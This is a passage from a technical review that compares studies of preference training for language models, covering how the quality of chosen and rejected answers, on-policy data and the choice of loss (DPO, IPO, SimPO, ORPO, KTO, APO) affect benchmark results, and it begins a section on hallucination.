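When the score gap between chosen and rejected answers was similar, better chosen answers raised the win rate by 8.7 points (33.0 against 24.3) and 7.1 points (28.4 against 21.3). Widening the gap with identical chosen answers added only 1.4 and 0.8 points. The paper also reports gains of 3.0 to 4.6 points from a wider gap at what it treats as constant chosen quality, but the chosen answers in those comparisons differ in score by 0.58 and 1.44, so part of the gain probably comes from that difference.

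Widening the gap while keeping the chosen answers identical also changed scores on MMLU, IFEval and GSM8K by less than a point. This is better evidence than the tier runs for Pan and colleagues' view, although they don't report results for this comparison on TruthfulQA, where the gap had mattered most.

### Pairs from seven sizes of Qwen

Geng and colleagues reached a different conclusion with the same starting model. They took seven Qwen 2.5 Instruct models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and built a dataset from each of the 21 possible pairings, always using the larger model's answer as the chosen one. The prompts all came from the same random subset of 100,000 Tülu 3 prompts. To measure the gap between the models in each pair, they had GPT-4o score 10,000 answers from each model from 1 to 5.

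The average score over 11 tests rose with the gap until the gap reached about 0.55 points. Above that, nearly all the datasets performed about equally well, whether the chosen answers came from the three-billion-parameter model or the largest one. The original Tülu 3 data fitted the same trend, although its developers had built it very differently, using many models and a judge.

The main exception was the dataset with chosen answers from the 1.5-billion-parameter model. It improved the starting model, but by less than its gap would predict. Geng and colleagues suggest that these answers were too weak, since this was the only source of chosen answers much worse than the starting model. When they compared the best dataset for each source, they found that better chosen answers added little once the source was about as good as the starting model. This comparison should have favoured the largest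 model, which had six possible partners, while the three-billion-parameter model had two. DPO with the smaller model's answers as chosen still gained more than SFT on the largest model's answers.

Two datasets made the model worse. Both paired chosen answers from the 72-billion-parameter model with rejected answers from either the 32- or the 14-billion-parameter model. The chosen answers were the strongest available, and they improved the model when paired with rejected answers from even smaller models, so the rejected answers must have caused the harm. During training, the chosen and rejected answers both became less probable. Geng and colleagues argue that both were much better than what the starting model could write, so DPO was discouraging good behaviour. The drop in probability resembles the likelihood displacement described earlier. Razin and colleagues found that displacement is worst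 when the model represents the two answers similarly, but nobody has measured that similarity for these pairs.

### Why the two studies disagree

One likely reason for the difference is the range of answer quality each study covered. UltraFeedback includes answers from early models such as Alpaca-7B and Pythia-12B, so Pan and colleagues' lower tiers probably contain many chosen answers worse than the starting model's own. Geng and colleagues also found that chosen quality matters in that range, but most of their chosen answers came from models at or above the starting model's level, where the effect of chosen quality had levelled off. Both sets of results could therefore fit a single curve, with performance rising steeply as chosen quality improves and then flattening. The AlpacaEval 2 scores don't fit this neatly, though, because going from high to best chosen answers still added 5.6 points.

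How much the data appears to matter also depends on the test. Pan and colleagues base most of their argument on AlpacaEval 2, where scores change a lot with the data. Across Geng and colleagues' three weak datasets from the Tülu experiment, AlpacaEval 2 scores ranged from 15.8 to 36.1, while the average over all 11 tests ranged only from 59.3 to 63.4. AlpacaEval 2 alone accounts for 1.8 points of that 4.1-point range.

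Pan and colleagues' conclusion looks weaker if we leave AlpacaEval 2 out of their UltraFeedback results and average the other four tests. Raising the quality of the chosen answers from low to best then adds just under 3 points, and lowering the quality of the rejected answers from high to worst adds just over 2. On Open Assistant 2, however, the same calculation gives 2.4 points for the chosen answers and 0.3 for the rejected ones, so the choice of test can explain only part of the disagreement.

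The two groups also judged quality differently. Pan and colleagues ranked the answers to each prompt with a reward model, so the chosen answer is always the better one by that model's scores. Geng and colleagues always chose the larger model's answer, which is sometimes worse. If the difference in quality between the two models' answers is normally distributed with a standard deviation of one point, the larger model writes the better answer in 58 per cent of pairs when the average gap is 0.2 points, and in 71 per cent when it is 0.55. A wider gap in Geng and colleagues' data therefore also means fewer mislabelled pairs, and some of the benefit that they attribute to the gap may come from these cleaner labels. A wider gap could not have made the labels cleaner in Pan and colleagues' data, where the reward model had already ordered every pair.

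The source of the rejected answers could also matter. In Pan and colleagues' data, many models wrote them, so two pairs with the same gap may differ in unrelated ways. In each of Geng and colleagues' datasets, one smaller model from the same family wrote them all, so the contrast is similar from pair to pair and probably easier to learn. That could help training, but it could also hurt, since Curci and colleagues found that models can learn a consistent difference in style instead of quality.

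Pan and colleagues used the same DPO settings for every dataset, with a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, a β of 0.1 and two passes through the data. Geng and colleagues made a single pass, at learning rates no higher than 10⁻⁷, and tuned the rate and β for each dataset. Fixed settings simplify the comparison, but they may suit some datasets better than others. Training on Geng and colleagues' 21 datasets with Pan and colleagues' settings, and reporting every test separately, would show how much the choice of settings matters.

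### Small revisions and large differences

Two answers can differ in ways that quality scores don't measure. D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, argue that most pairs differ in many ways unrelated to quality, and that a preference loss can't separate these differences from the ones that matter. Their method, CLAIR (contrastive learning from AI revisions), limits the irrelevant differences by having a stronger model improve the starting model's answer with as few changes as possible. The revision becomes the chosen answer and the original becomes the rejected one. In one example, the original answer counts two Paris restaurants in a table that lists three, and the revision corrects the number and keeps most of the rest.

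They tested the idea with Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 32,000 UltraFeedback prompts, using GPT-4-turbo as judge and reviser. They built four datasets from the same prompts:

- Judged answers from other models, taken from UltraFeedback. About 80 per cent of the chosen answers came from models weaker than the starting model.
- Judged answers from the starting model itself, with two samples for each prompt.
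- CLAIR pairs, with the starting model's answer as rejected and GPT-4-turbo's revision of it as chosen.
- Pairs with the starting model's answer as rejected and a completely new answer from GPT-4-turbo as chosen.

The revisions stayed close to the originals, as measured by word overlap (the number of tokens that two answers share divided by the number that occur in either). The overlap was 43 per cent for the CLAIR pairs and 24 per cent for the pairs with new GPT-4-turbo answers.

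D'Oosterlinck and colleagues also designed their own family of losses, anchored preference optimisation (APO). Unlike the DPO loss, APO specifies whether each answer should gain or lose probability. In the notation used earlier, two of its versions are

APO-zero loss = −σ(β × Δ(c)) + σ(β × Δ(r))

APO-down loss = σ(β × Δ(c)) − σ(β × [Δ(c) − Δ(r)])

APO-zero raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one. It suits data in which the chosen answers are better than the model's own. APO-down lowers the probability of both answers, but lowers the rejected one's more. It suits data in which even the chosen answers are worse than the model's own.

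The main test was MixEval-Hard, a collection of difficult questions with known answers. The table gives gains in percentage points on two 2024 versions of the test, which contain different questions.

| Pairs | DPO, June | SFT, June | APO-zero, June | DPO, August | SFT, August | APO-zero, August |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other models' answers, judged | +1.10 | −1.95 | +0.80 | +4.30 | +2.85 | +4.65 |
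| Own answers, judged | +4.00 | +0.65 | +4.65 | +5.20 | +4.20 | +5.35 |
| Revision over own answer (CLAIR) | +0.55 | +0.65 | +7.65 | +5.05 | +2.70 | +5.95 |
| New GPT-4-turbo answer over own | −5.00 | +2.45 | −1.70 | −3.10 | +5.05 | −4.85 |

All these figures are somewhat inflated, because each is the best result from 18 checkpoints, one saved after each pass through the data. For CLAIR with APO-zero, the gain on the June questions averaged 2.93 across the checkpoints, compared with 7.65 for the best one. The reported June results for SFT on the model's own answers and SFT on the CLAIR revisions are identical, even in standard deviation, so one set may be a copying mistake.

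The bottom row is the best evidence on whether chosen quality or the gap matters more. Its chosen answers came from a much stronger model and its rejected answers from the starting model, so the data should work well by either measure. SFT on the chosen answers improved the model on both versions of the test, but DPO on the full pairs made it worse on both. The chosen answers were therefore useful, but their contrast with the rejected ones was harmful under this loss.

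D'Oosterlinck and colleagues think that many of the differences between the two models' answers were irrelevant, and that DPO learned them anyway. The minimiser derived earlier suggests how this could happen. When the rejected answers come from the starting model and β is small, DPO strongly exaggerates whatever is more common in the chosen answers, including habits of wording and layout. Pan and colleagues also paired strong chosen answers with the model's own rejected ones in their online DPO, without such damage. But they sampled new rejected answers throughout training, which limits the exaggeration, and stopped after two passes through the data instead of 18.

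With CLAIR pairs, DPO avoided the damage even though GPT-4-turbo again produced the chosen answers. The evidence that CLAIR pairs are better than ordinary judged pairs is weaker. Under DPO, CLAIR pairs produced smaller gains than judged pairs of the model's own answers on both versions of MixEval-Hard and on AlpacaEval 2, where the gains were 2.65 and 4.98 points respectively. CLAIR's best result also required the APO-zero loss. With that loss, its lead over the judged pairs was 3.0 points on the June version of MixEval-Hard but only 0.6 on the August version.

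According to the paper, CLAIR does poorly with DPO because DPO behaves like APO-zero at first and like APO-down later, and ends up lowering the probability of revisions that were better than the model's own answers. How good a dataset is can therefore depend on the loss, so it is risky to rank datasets by testing them with DPO alone.

### Answers from the model being trained

On-policy answers avoid one of these problems, because if the starting model wrote both answers, its usual style doesn't distinguish the chosen one from the rejected one. Tajwar, Singh and colleagues recommended such data in their 2024 paper, *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*. In the CLAIR experiments, DPO also gained more from the model's own judged answers than from other models' answers. But the other models were mostly weaker, so the answers differed in quality as well as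 authorship.

*3D-Properties* (Yan, Miao and colleagues, 2024) varied the source of the chosen and rejected answers separately, using mathematics problems and two Baichuan2 models of 13 and 33 billion parameters. For on-policy answers, each model wrote eight solutions to a problem, and GPT-4, given the reference solution, picked the best and the worst. For off-policy answers, the chosen answer was the reference solution from the MATH dataset, and the rejected answer came from Qwen1.5-7B, an older model. The table gives the percentage of test solutions to which GPT-4 awarded full marks.

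| Chosen answer | Rejected answer | 13B model | 33B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | None | 32.2 | 44.5 |
| Own | Own | 37.1 | 47.5 |
| Reference solution | Own | 32.9 | 44.2 |
| Own | Qwen1.5-7B | 28.3 | 44.5 |
| Reference solution | Qwen1.5-7B | 26.8 | 46.6 |

Both models did best when the chosen and rejected answers were both their own. DPO harmed the smaller model when the rejected answers came from Qwen. The pattern is weaker for the larger model, whose second-best result came from pairs containing none of its own answers.

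A common recipe for mathematics uses a known correct solution as the chosen answer and the model's own mistake as the rejected one. In this study, it barely improved either model. Like the pairs with new GPT-4-turbo answers, these pairs have good chosen answers, and who wrote an answer almost always determines whether it is chosen or rejected. However, the reference solutions may also be short or oddly formatted compared with the models' own. The study did not include SFT on these solutions, so we can't tell whether the poor result came from the contrast between chosen and rejected answers or from the solutions themselves.

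Yan and colleagues explain the advantage of on-policy answers by how quickly the rejected answer's probability falls. If we differentiate the DPO loss by the probability of each answer, the derivative for the rejected answer divided by the one for the chosen answer is

−π(c | x) / π(r | x)

The size of this ratio grows without limit as the rejected answer's probability approaches zero. The loss then does little except lower that probability further, and probability shifts to answers outside the data. An off-policy rejected answer starts out unlikely, so it reaches this stage sooner. In a toy network with four prompts and ten possible answers, Yan and colleagues gave on-policy answers a starting probability of 0.12 and off-policy answers 0.02. When the chosen and rejected answers were both on-policy, the correct answer's probability peaked at about 0.6 and little probability shifted to answers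 outside the data.

The ratio alone doesn't prove that training becomes unstable. For log-probabilities, which the gradient in the first section uses, the pushes on the two answers are always equal in size, and both shrink as the margin grows. The Baichuan2 measurements support the explanation better, because the rejected answers lost probability most slowly when the model had written both answers.

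Pan and colleagues asked whether adding a few on-policy answers improves an existing dataset. They selected 10 or 20 per cent of the prompts, had the starting model write eight answers to each, and paired the highest-scoring one with the existing chosen answer. The model's answer could become the chosen one if it scored higher. But they report the same average chosen quality with and without the added answers, so the model's answers seem to have served mainly as new rejected answers.

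Replacing 10 per cent of the pairs raised the AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 34.5 to 39.4 when the best answers were used as chosen and the low tier as rejected. GSM8K rose from 80.8 to 82.2, while TruthfulQA fell from 58.6 to 56.7. Replacing 20 per cent did no better. The gain on AlpacaEval 2 was only 1 to 2 points when the chosen answers were poorer. The exact figure is unclear because the paper's baseline combines the low tier's test results with the medium tier's quality score.

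Pan and colleagues take this as evidence that on-policy answers help only if the chosen answers are good. It also seems to conflict with their view that rejected answers matter little. If the chosen answers really stayed the same, new rejected answers for a tenth of the prompts raised the win rate by 4.9 points, more than any change in the tier of rejected answers across the whole dataset. The new answers were the model's best attempts, so they probably narrowed the quality gap between chosen and rejected answers, and their source seems to have mattered more than how bad they were.

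Pan and colleagues kept the share of on-policy answers low because earlier work had reported that too many can make training unstable. But Yan and colleagues found that DPO was most stable when all the answers were on-policy. The studies differ in their models, tasks and ways of choosing answers, and neither tried the full range of proportions, so the best share remains unknown.

### Prompts and wrong labels in real datasets

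Public preference datasets also differ in their prompts, which most of these experiments held constant. Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) compared five of these datasets in *When Data Is the Algorithm*, keeping the training settings fixed. They trained eight models on each dataset and ran 14 tests. The table gives the average scores for two of the models, both of which had already been through SFT on the Tülu 3 data.

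| DPO data | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 50.1 | 56.6 |
| Tülu 3 | 54.0 | 59.6 |
| ORPO mix | 52.1 | 58.5 |
| UltraFeedback | 51.4 | 58.4 |
| HelpSteer | 50.4 | 57.0 |
| Code-Preference-Pairs | 50.2 | 58.1 |

The Tülu 3 data did best on average, but it was also the largest dataset and covered a wide range of tasks. Code-Preference-Pairs contains only programming problems. It raised the Llama model's score on HumanEval, a programming test, from 57.9 to 70.7, more than any other dataset. But it lowered the score on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, from 55.0 to 45.1. The subject of the prompts can therefore determine which tests improve, whatever the quality of the answers.

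Djuhera and colleagues also checked the labels with an independent reward model. In four of the five datasets, it scored the chosen answer higher in only 70 to 80 per cent of pairs. A disagreement doesn't prove that the original label was wrong, since reward models make mistakes and some pairs are nearly tied. But Pan and colleagues found that where a reward model and a language-model judge disagreed, DPO worked better when it was trained on the reward model's choices. Good labels are not enough on their own, because Code-Preference-Pairs had the highest agreement but gave the Llama model the smallest average gain.

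Djuhera and colleagues then combined the five datasets and kept only pairs with a clear prompt, a chosen answer that their reward model preferred, and a reasonably high score for that answer. This left 170,000 pairs, 37 per cent fewer than in the Tülu 3 data. Training on them gave better results than training on the Tülu 3 data for six of the eight models, but by less than a point each time. The filtered set was weak on IFEval and programming, so the researchers added 17,000 mathematics and programming pairs and 3,000 pairs on information seeking and reasoning. The final dataset, UltraMix, beat the Tülu 3 data on all eight models, by 1.1 to 2.5 points.

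Removing many doubtful pairs did little harm and improved scores slightly on average. Adding 20,000 pairs on selected subjects raised every model's average by a further 0.9 to 1.9 points. This second gain may be overstated, because the researchers chose the subjects after seeing where models trained on the filtered dataset scored poorly, then measured the improvement on the same tests.

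## How much does changing the loss matter on fixed data?

When researchers keep the preference pairs fixed and tune each method carefully, most preference losses perform similarly to DPO. The main exception is a gap of about five points on AlpacaEval 2 between losses that compare the two answers in a pair and losses that score each answer separately. Poor tuning can produce larger gaps, and has probably made some losses look much worse than they are.

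### DPO and PPO in 2024

Early studies often compared DPO with the method it was meant to replace, RLHF, which usually uses the reinforcement learning algorithm proximal policy optimisation (PPO). In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) varied both the data and the algorithm. They first used DPO to train Tülu 2, a chat model with 13 billion parameters, on each of 14 preference datasets separately. The model's average score over six groups of tests was 56.8 before DPO, and afterwards ranged from 51.5 with votes from Chatbot Arena to 61.0 with UltraFeedback.

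They then trained the model with both DPO and PPO on five of the datasets. PPO did better every time, by 0.1 to 1.2 points and by 0.7 on average. It was ahead by 2.9 points on coding, 2.3 on safety and 1.3 on reasoning, but behind by 2.5 on truthfulness.

The dataset therefore seems to matter much more than the algorithm, although these figures exaggerate the contrast. About half of the 9.5-point range comes from two Chatbot Arena datasets that made the model much less safe. Without them, the range is 56.2 to 61.0. The datasets also differ in size, from about 7,000 pairs to 500,000. In addition, the gap between the best and worst of 14 datasets will tend to be larger than an average difference between two methods.

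PPO's lead also can't be attributed to the loss alone, because although both methods used the same labelled pairs, PPO trains on new answers that the model writes during training. In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) found that PPO outperformed DPO on tasks from dialogue to competitive programming. A model can minimise the DPO loss by moving probability to answers that appear in no pair. Their theory suggests that PPO's new answers help guard against this, because PPO penalises any drift from the reference model that those answers reveal. They also found that DPO worked better when the preference data were closer to what the model itself writes.

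### How the other losses differ from DPO

Comparisons between DPO and its variants come closer to isolating the loss, because every method trains on the same stored pairs. Four of the best-known variants are:

- IPO (identity preference optimisation) sets a target of 1/(2β) for the margin Δ(c) − Δ(r) and penalises the squared distance from it. The DPO loss keeps falling however large the margin gets.
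- SimPO (simple preference optimisation) has no reference model. It scores an answer by its average log-probability per token, multiplied by β, and aims for the chosen answer to lead by at least a fixed amount, γ.
- ORPO (odds ratio preference optimisation) also has no reference model. It compares the odds of the two answers, p/(1 − p), where p is an answer's probability adjusted for length, and adds the SFT loss on the chosen answer.
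- KTO (Kahneman–Tversky optimisation) needs no pairs, only answers labelled good or bad. It pushes the shift of a good answer above a baseline and that of a bad answer below it. The baseline is the model's average drift from the reference model.

Gorbatovski and colleagues sort preference losses into two types. If s(y) is the score that a loss gives to an answer, such as β × Δ(y) in DPO, the types are

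pairwise loss = f( s(c) − s(r) )

pointwise loss = g( s(c) ) + h( s(r) )

DPO, IPO and SimPO are pairwise losses, and so is ORPO without its SFT term. APO-zero, from the previous section, is pointwise. KTO, which Gorbatovski and colleagues did not test, would also count as pointwise if we treat its baseline as fixed.

The two types of loss treat likelihood displacement differently. In the worked example from the first section, the DPO loss was the same whether the chosen and rejected answers shifted by +5 and −5 or by −5 and −15. The APO-zero loss at the same β is −0.245 in the first case and −0.195 in the second, so it is higher when the chosen answer loses probability. Pointwise losses have done worse in most of the experiments despite this apparent advantage.

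### How tuning changes the ranking

*SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024), which introduced the SimPO loss, compared nine preference losses on UltraFeedback, starting from a Mistral 7B model trained by SFT on UltraChat. The SFT model had a length-controlled win rate of 8.4% on AlpacaEval 2. SimPO raised it to 21.5%, DPO to 15.1%, ORPO to 14.7%, KTO to 13.1% and IPO to 11.8%. On these figures, changing only the loss can change the win rate by almost ten points.

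Gorbatovski and colleagues later used the same base model and the same two datasets, and most of the spread in win rates disappeared. IPO now had the highest win rate, at 24.5%, and DPO, SimPO and ORPO were within about two percentage points of it.

The range of β values is a likely reason for the change. Meng and colleagues tuned every method and warned that earlier papers may have published weak baselines because they tuned too little, but Meng and colleagues tried no β below 0.01 for DPO or IPO. Gorbatovski and colleagues later found that the best β for Mistral was 0.005 for DPO and 0.001 for IPO. Lowering β from 0.01 to 0.001 raises IPO's target margin from 50 to 500. The β range may not explain the whole change, because the studies also used different learning rates for SFT, and Gorbatovski and colleagues removed the SFT term from ORPO.

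β mattered even more for ASFT (aligned supervised fine-tuning), a pointwise loss that uses the same odds as ORPO. The original ASFT and ORPO losses have no β, which amounts to setting it to 1. When Gorbatovski and colleagues added β and tuned it, ASFT's win rate rose by 43.4 points on summarisation and by 8.3 on AlpacaEval 2. ORPO gained 7.0 and 3.5 points. Without this change, ASFT would have seemed only slightly better than no preference training on the summarisation task.

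### Eight losses in one pipeline

In their main comparison, Gorbatovski and colleagues tuned four pairwise and four pointwise losses. The pointwise losses were APO-zero, ASFT, NCA (noise contrastive alignment) and Cal-DPO (calibrated DPO). Every run within a set-up started from the same SFT model.

The choice of loss made little difference to summarisation. GPT-4o compared 500 summaries by Llama 3.2 3B with reference summaries. The model won 35.6 per cent of the comparisons before preference training and between 87.2 and 92.6 per cent after it, across all eight losses. Seven of the losses gave win rates between 90.2 and 92.6 per cent, and the standard error is about 1.3 points, so the ranking of those seven means little.

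The next table gives the best result for each loss on harder tasks. The Llama models trained on UltraFeedback, and their scores are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2. The Qwen 2.5 models trained on pairs of mathematical solutions, and their scores are average accuracies on six mathematics tests.

| Loss | Type | Llama 3B | Llama 8B | Qwen 7B | Qwen 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | | 5.0 | 10.3 | 22.2 | 24.0 |
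| DPO | Pairwise | 11.4 | 26.8 | 30.2 | 32.8 |
| IPO | Pairwise | 11.2 | 28.2 | 30.0 | 32.3 |
| SimPO | Pairwise | 10.6 | 27.7 | 28.9 | 31.5 |
| ORPO, no SFT term | Pairwise | 10.7 | 28.3 | 29.7 | 32.8 |
| APO-zero | Pointwise | 10.4 | 23.2 | 28.4 | 30.8 |
| NCA | Pointwise | 10.3 | 23.2 | 28.6 | 30.8 |
| Cal-DPO | Pointwise | 10.6 | 23.2 | 29.4 | 31.0 |
| ASFT | Pointwise | 10.6 | 20.8 | 29.0 | 30.8 |

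For the eight-billion-parameter Llama, every pairwise loss beat every pointwise one, and the two groups differed by 5.1 points on average. Mistral 7B showed the same separation. Of the 70 ways to split eight losses into two groups of four, the actual split gives the largest gap, so the p-value is 1/70, or 0.014. For the three-billion-parameter Llama, the gap in length-controlled win rate was only 0.5 points, which could be chance.

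Even so, the pointwise losses more than doubled the larger Llama's win rate. Their gain was about 70 per cent of the average gain from the pairwise losses, so the choice between the two types matters less than doing preference training at all.

The eight losses also differ in other ways, so comparing the groups doesn't isolate the effect of using a pairwise loss. ORPO and ASFT are better matched because both score answers by their odds, and ORPO, the pairwise loss, scored 7.4 points higher on the larger Llama. Gorbatovski and colleagues also took two other scoring rules from the literature and built a pairwise and a pointwise loss from each. On the mathematics tests, the pairwise versions scored 0.2 and 0.3 points higher with the smaller Qwen model, and 2.4 and 0.9 points higher with the larger one.

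### Why comparing the two answers might help

Gorbatovski and colleagues attribute the gap to prompt-specific bias, where a model can score all the answers to one prompt higher than all the answers to another. Raising both scores in a pair by the same amount leaves a pairwise loss unchanged but usually changes a pointwise loss, so a pointwise loss also trains the model to adjust the overall level of scores for each prompt.

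Suppose the chosen answer has a score of 3 and the rejected one a score of 2, so the order is right and the margin is 1. ASFT's pointwise loss is −log σ(3) − log σ(−2) = 2.18. If both scores fell by 2.5, to 0.5 and −0.5, this loss would drop to 0.95, but a DPO-type loss would stay at 0.313 because the margin is unchanged. The pointwise loss therefore rewards a change that does nothing to separate good answers from bad ones. If the model has limited capacity, learning such changes may leave less of it for pairs that the model still ranks wrongly.

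The explanation predicts a gap only for tasks of medium difficulty. On an easy task the model has enough capacity to do both jobs, and on a very hard task it can do neither well. To test this, Gorbatovski and colleagues trained tiny networks to rank pairs of answers, after adding a constant to both answers' scores for half of the prompts. With one hidden unit, the results for the two types of loss overlapped. With three, the pairwise losses were more accurate, and with more than four the difference disappeared. Without the added constant, all the losses were equally accurate at every network size.

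The toy results match the pattern in the language models if summarisation counts as easy and UltraFeedback as hard for the smaller Llama and medium for the larger one. But the study has no independent measure of difficulty, so it's hard to say in advance whether a new task would be easy, medium or hard. The explanation predicts higher prompt bias after pairwise training. This was true of the larger Llama, but the results for the smaller one were mixed.

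### The effect of an SFT term on mathematics

Scores on most general tests changed little when Meng and colleagues swapped losses, but GSM8K scores changed a lot. They trained Llama-3-8B by SFT on UltraChat, then trained it on UltraFeedback with each of the nine losses. MMLU scores were all within a point of each other. On GSM8K, the SFT model scored 46.3, and scores after preference training ranged from 22.7 with IPO to 50.0 with ORPO.

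Meng and colleagues suggest that ORPO did well because of its SFT term, and their results for other losses support this. The four losses with such a term had GSM8K scores between 44.3 and 50.0, while the five without one, including DPO and SimPO, scored between 22.7 and 39.3. Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 68.7 before preference training, between 64.6 and 67.4 after training with an SFT term, and between 43.9 and 58.2 after training without one. One possible reason is that the term stops the chosen answer from becoming less probable. Such a drop could be especially harmful in mathematics, where changing a single token can make a solution wrong.

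The pattern did not hold for Mistral. In the version that started from UltraChat, KTO, which has no SFT term, scored 38.5, while RRHF, an older ranking loss that has one, scored 4.8. An SFT term can also limit gains in conversation. When Gorbatovski and colleagues kept ORPO's SFT term in their UltraFeedback-only test, the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 13.4%, compared with 24.1% without it. The best loss may therefore depend on which test a developer cares about.

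How much the loss matters may also depend on the model. *Insights into Alignment* (Saeidi, Verma and colleagues, 2024) compared DPO, IPO, KTO and CPO (contrastive preference optimisation, which combines a preference loss with an SFT term) on UltraFeedback with a version of Mistral 7B. KTO did best on every kind of test except MMLU, and did particularly well on GSM8K. Meng and colleagues also found KTO far ahead of DPO on GSM8K with Mistral, by 38.5 to 21.8. But with Llama-3-8B, KTO scored 39.0 and DPO 38.7, so KTO's advantage does not seem to hold across models.

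### Twenty variants on GSM8K

Li tested the most losses, training a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model with DPO and 19 variants of it. Li ran each method five times with different random seeds. DPO averaged 49.8 on GSM8K. No variant beat it by a statistically significant margin, and SimPO, at 38.2, was significantly worse.

ORPO did best, with an average of 53.9. Its lead of 4.1 points has a p-value of 0.013, which would normally count as significant. But with 19 comparisons, chance alone will often produce a p-value below 0.05, so Li divided the usual threshold by 19, to about 0.0026. ORPO missed this threshold, and given the variation between runs, it would have needed a lead of roughly six points to meet it. That makes it hard to accept Li's statement that five seeds are enough to detect a one-point difference with 80 per cent probability. The experiment rules out very large improvements,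 but not smaller ones that would still be useful.

The ranking of the variants may also be informative. The top two were ORPO and DPOP, a version of DPO with an extra term to keep the probability of the chosen answer from falling. Losses with an SFT term had also tended to do well on GSM8K in the earlier Llama experiments. This pattern is suggestive, but confirming it would require a new experiment with more seeds.

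Li also found that a software bug had presented the training data in the same order in every run. For 12 of the 20 methods, the final training loss was identical across all five seeds, yet the reported GSM8K scores vary between seeds for every method, so it is unclear what that variation measures. After fixing the bug, Li repeated five of the methods with three seeds each. IPO averaged 52.2 and DPO 49.1, and every IPO run beat every DPO run, so there may be real differences of a few points between these losses.

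SimPO's poor result is probably due more to its settings than its formula. Li writes that each variant used its published default settings, but lists SimPO's β as 0.1 and its γ as 0.5. Meng and colleagues recommend a β between 2.0 and 2.5, at least 20 times as high. SimPO's target is for the chosen answer's average log-probability per token to exceed the rejected answer's by γ/β. With β = 2 and γ = 1, which Meng and colleagues used for Llama-3-8B, this difference is 0.5, so the chosen answer's tokens must be about 1.6 times as probable on average as the rejected answer's. With Li's settings the difference is 5, and they must be about 148 times as probable. The loss then keeps pushing hard on nearly every pair, including those the model already ranks correctly.

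For mathematics, even the recommended range for β may be too low. When Gorbatovski and colleagues tuned SimPO for the Qwen models in the earlier table, the best β was 20, the highest value they tried. But a low β doesn't always ruin SimPO. In Li's experiments at the seven-billion-parameter scale, SimPO used a low β and still scored 85.8, the best of the preference losses, although much of its lead came from writing answers in the format that the test requires.

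Li concludes that the choice of loss changes scores by about one point, while the choice between SFT and preference training changes them by about ten. Both figures are doubtful. At seven billion parameters, the scores for DPO, IPO, KTO and SimPO differed by more than five points, ranging from 80.2 to 85.8. The ten-point figure comes from the runs described earlier, in which SFT beat DPO at 1.5 billion parameters and lost to it at seven billion. In those runs, SFT used reference solutions while the preference losses used self-generated pairs, so neither result can be attributed to the loss.

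A smaller test outside mathematics also gives little reason to replace DPO. *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization* (2026) studies models trained to write product reviews in the style of particular users. In preliminary runs on two such tasks, IPO, CPO, KTO and ORPO did not consistently beat DPO, and in several cases did noticeably worse.

### Why similar results do not make the preference loss unimportant

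These comparisons don't show that SFT would do just as well, because every loss in them learns from the rejected answers.

The gradients make the difference clear. For DPO and IPO, a training step on one pair has the form

step = weight × [ gradient of log π(c) − gradient of log π(r) ]

DPO and IPO differ only in the weight they give each pair's gradient. In DPO, the weight shrinks towards zero as the margin grows. In IPO, it is proportional to the distance from the target margin and becomes negative if the margin exceeds the target. SimPO has a similar form to DPO but divides each answer's gradient by the answer's length. Replacing DPO with IPO or SimPO therefore mostly changes how strongly each pair affects the model, whereas SFT removes the rejected answer's gradient completely.

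This is why different preference losses can give very similar results that still differ from those of SFT. In the UltraFeedback-only test by Gorbatovski and colleagues, DPO and ORPO without its SFT term scored within 0.7 points of each other, but both scored more than 16 points above the SFT model they started from. The sycophancy experiments on the Olmo 3 pairs, described in the first section, showed the same pattern.

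Testing this for mathematics would take only one more set of runs in Li's design, using SFT on the chosen answers from the self-generated pairs. If those runs matched DPO, the reference solutions would not be needed to explain SFT's good results at small sizes. If the runs fell well short of DPO, the difference would have to come from the rejected answers or the way the loss uses them.

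## What do DPO and supervised training do to hallucination?

DPO and supervised fine-tuning (SFT) can each reduce or increase hallucination, depending largely on where the training answers come from. DPO has worked best on pairs that contrast a model's own true and false answers, where it has beaten SFT. The same loss has made models hallucinate far more when the chosen answers came from a better-informed source than the rejected ones did. The main exception is code completion, where SFT on the chosen answers worked well and DPO on the full pairs failed badly.

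### How the studies measure hallucination

Hallucination here means false or unsupported content that a model states as fact. The usual measure for long answers is FActScore. One language model splits an answer into short claims, such as "Yo-Yo Ma was born in 1951", and another checks each claim against Wikipedia. The score is the percentage of claims that Wikipedia supports. A model can raise its score by saying less. An answer with 15 true and 15 false claims scores 50 per cent, while one with six true and two false claims scores 75 per cent but tells the reader less, so the numbers of true and false claims also matter.

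Other studies measure accuracy on short questions with known answers, or have a judge model rate each answer from 0 to 10 and count low ratings as hallucinations. In code completion, the measure is exact match, the percentage of completions identical to what the developer wrote, so a different but valid completion counts as a failure.

### Why true answers can teach a model to guess

Suppose a biography in the SFT data says that an obscure chemist was born in Graz in 1911, and this fact was absent from the model's earlier training data. SFT still raises the probability of "Graz" and "1911". The model may memorise these two facts, but it also learns to give an exact place and year for other people, so it guesses confidently when it has no information about them.

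The SFT loss can also penalise a correct answer for its wording. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, imagine a model that nearly always answers "idk, probably Paris?" when asked where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. The answer is correct, but the model's loss is high on any training text that words it differently. A model that spreads its probability over many wordings and cities, including wrong ones, can have a lower loss. DPO can directly lower the probability of a wrong city if the rejected answers contain such mistakes.

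### Ranking a model's own answers

Tian and colleagues built pairs of this kind without human labels. They had Llama-1-7B write ten short biographies of each of 296 people, and six answers to each of 900 questions about medical conditions. They scored every response for truthfulness, then paired each response with every other response to the same prompt and marked the more truthful one as chosen. This produced up to about 13,000 pairs for each task.

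They scored truthfulness with FActScore and with a second method that used no outside information. In the second method, GPT-3.5 turned each claim into a question, Llama-1-7B answered it 20 times, and the share of answers that matched the most common one served as the model's confidence in the claim. The table gives the percentage of true claims about new people and conditions.

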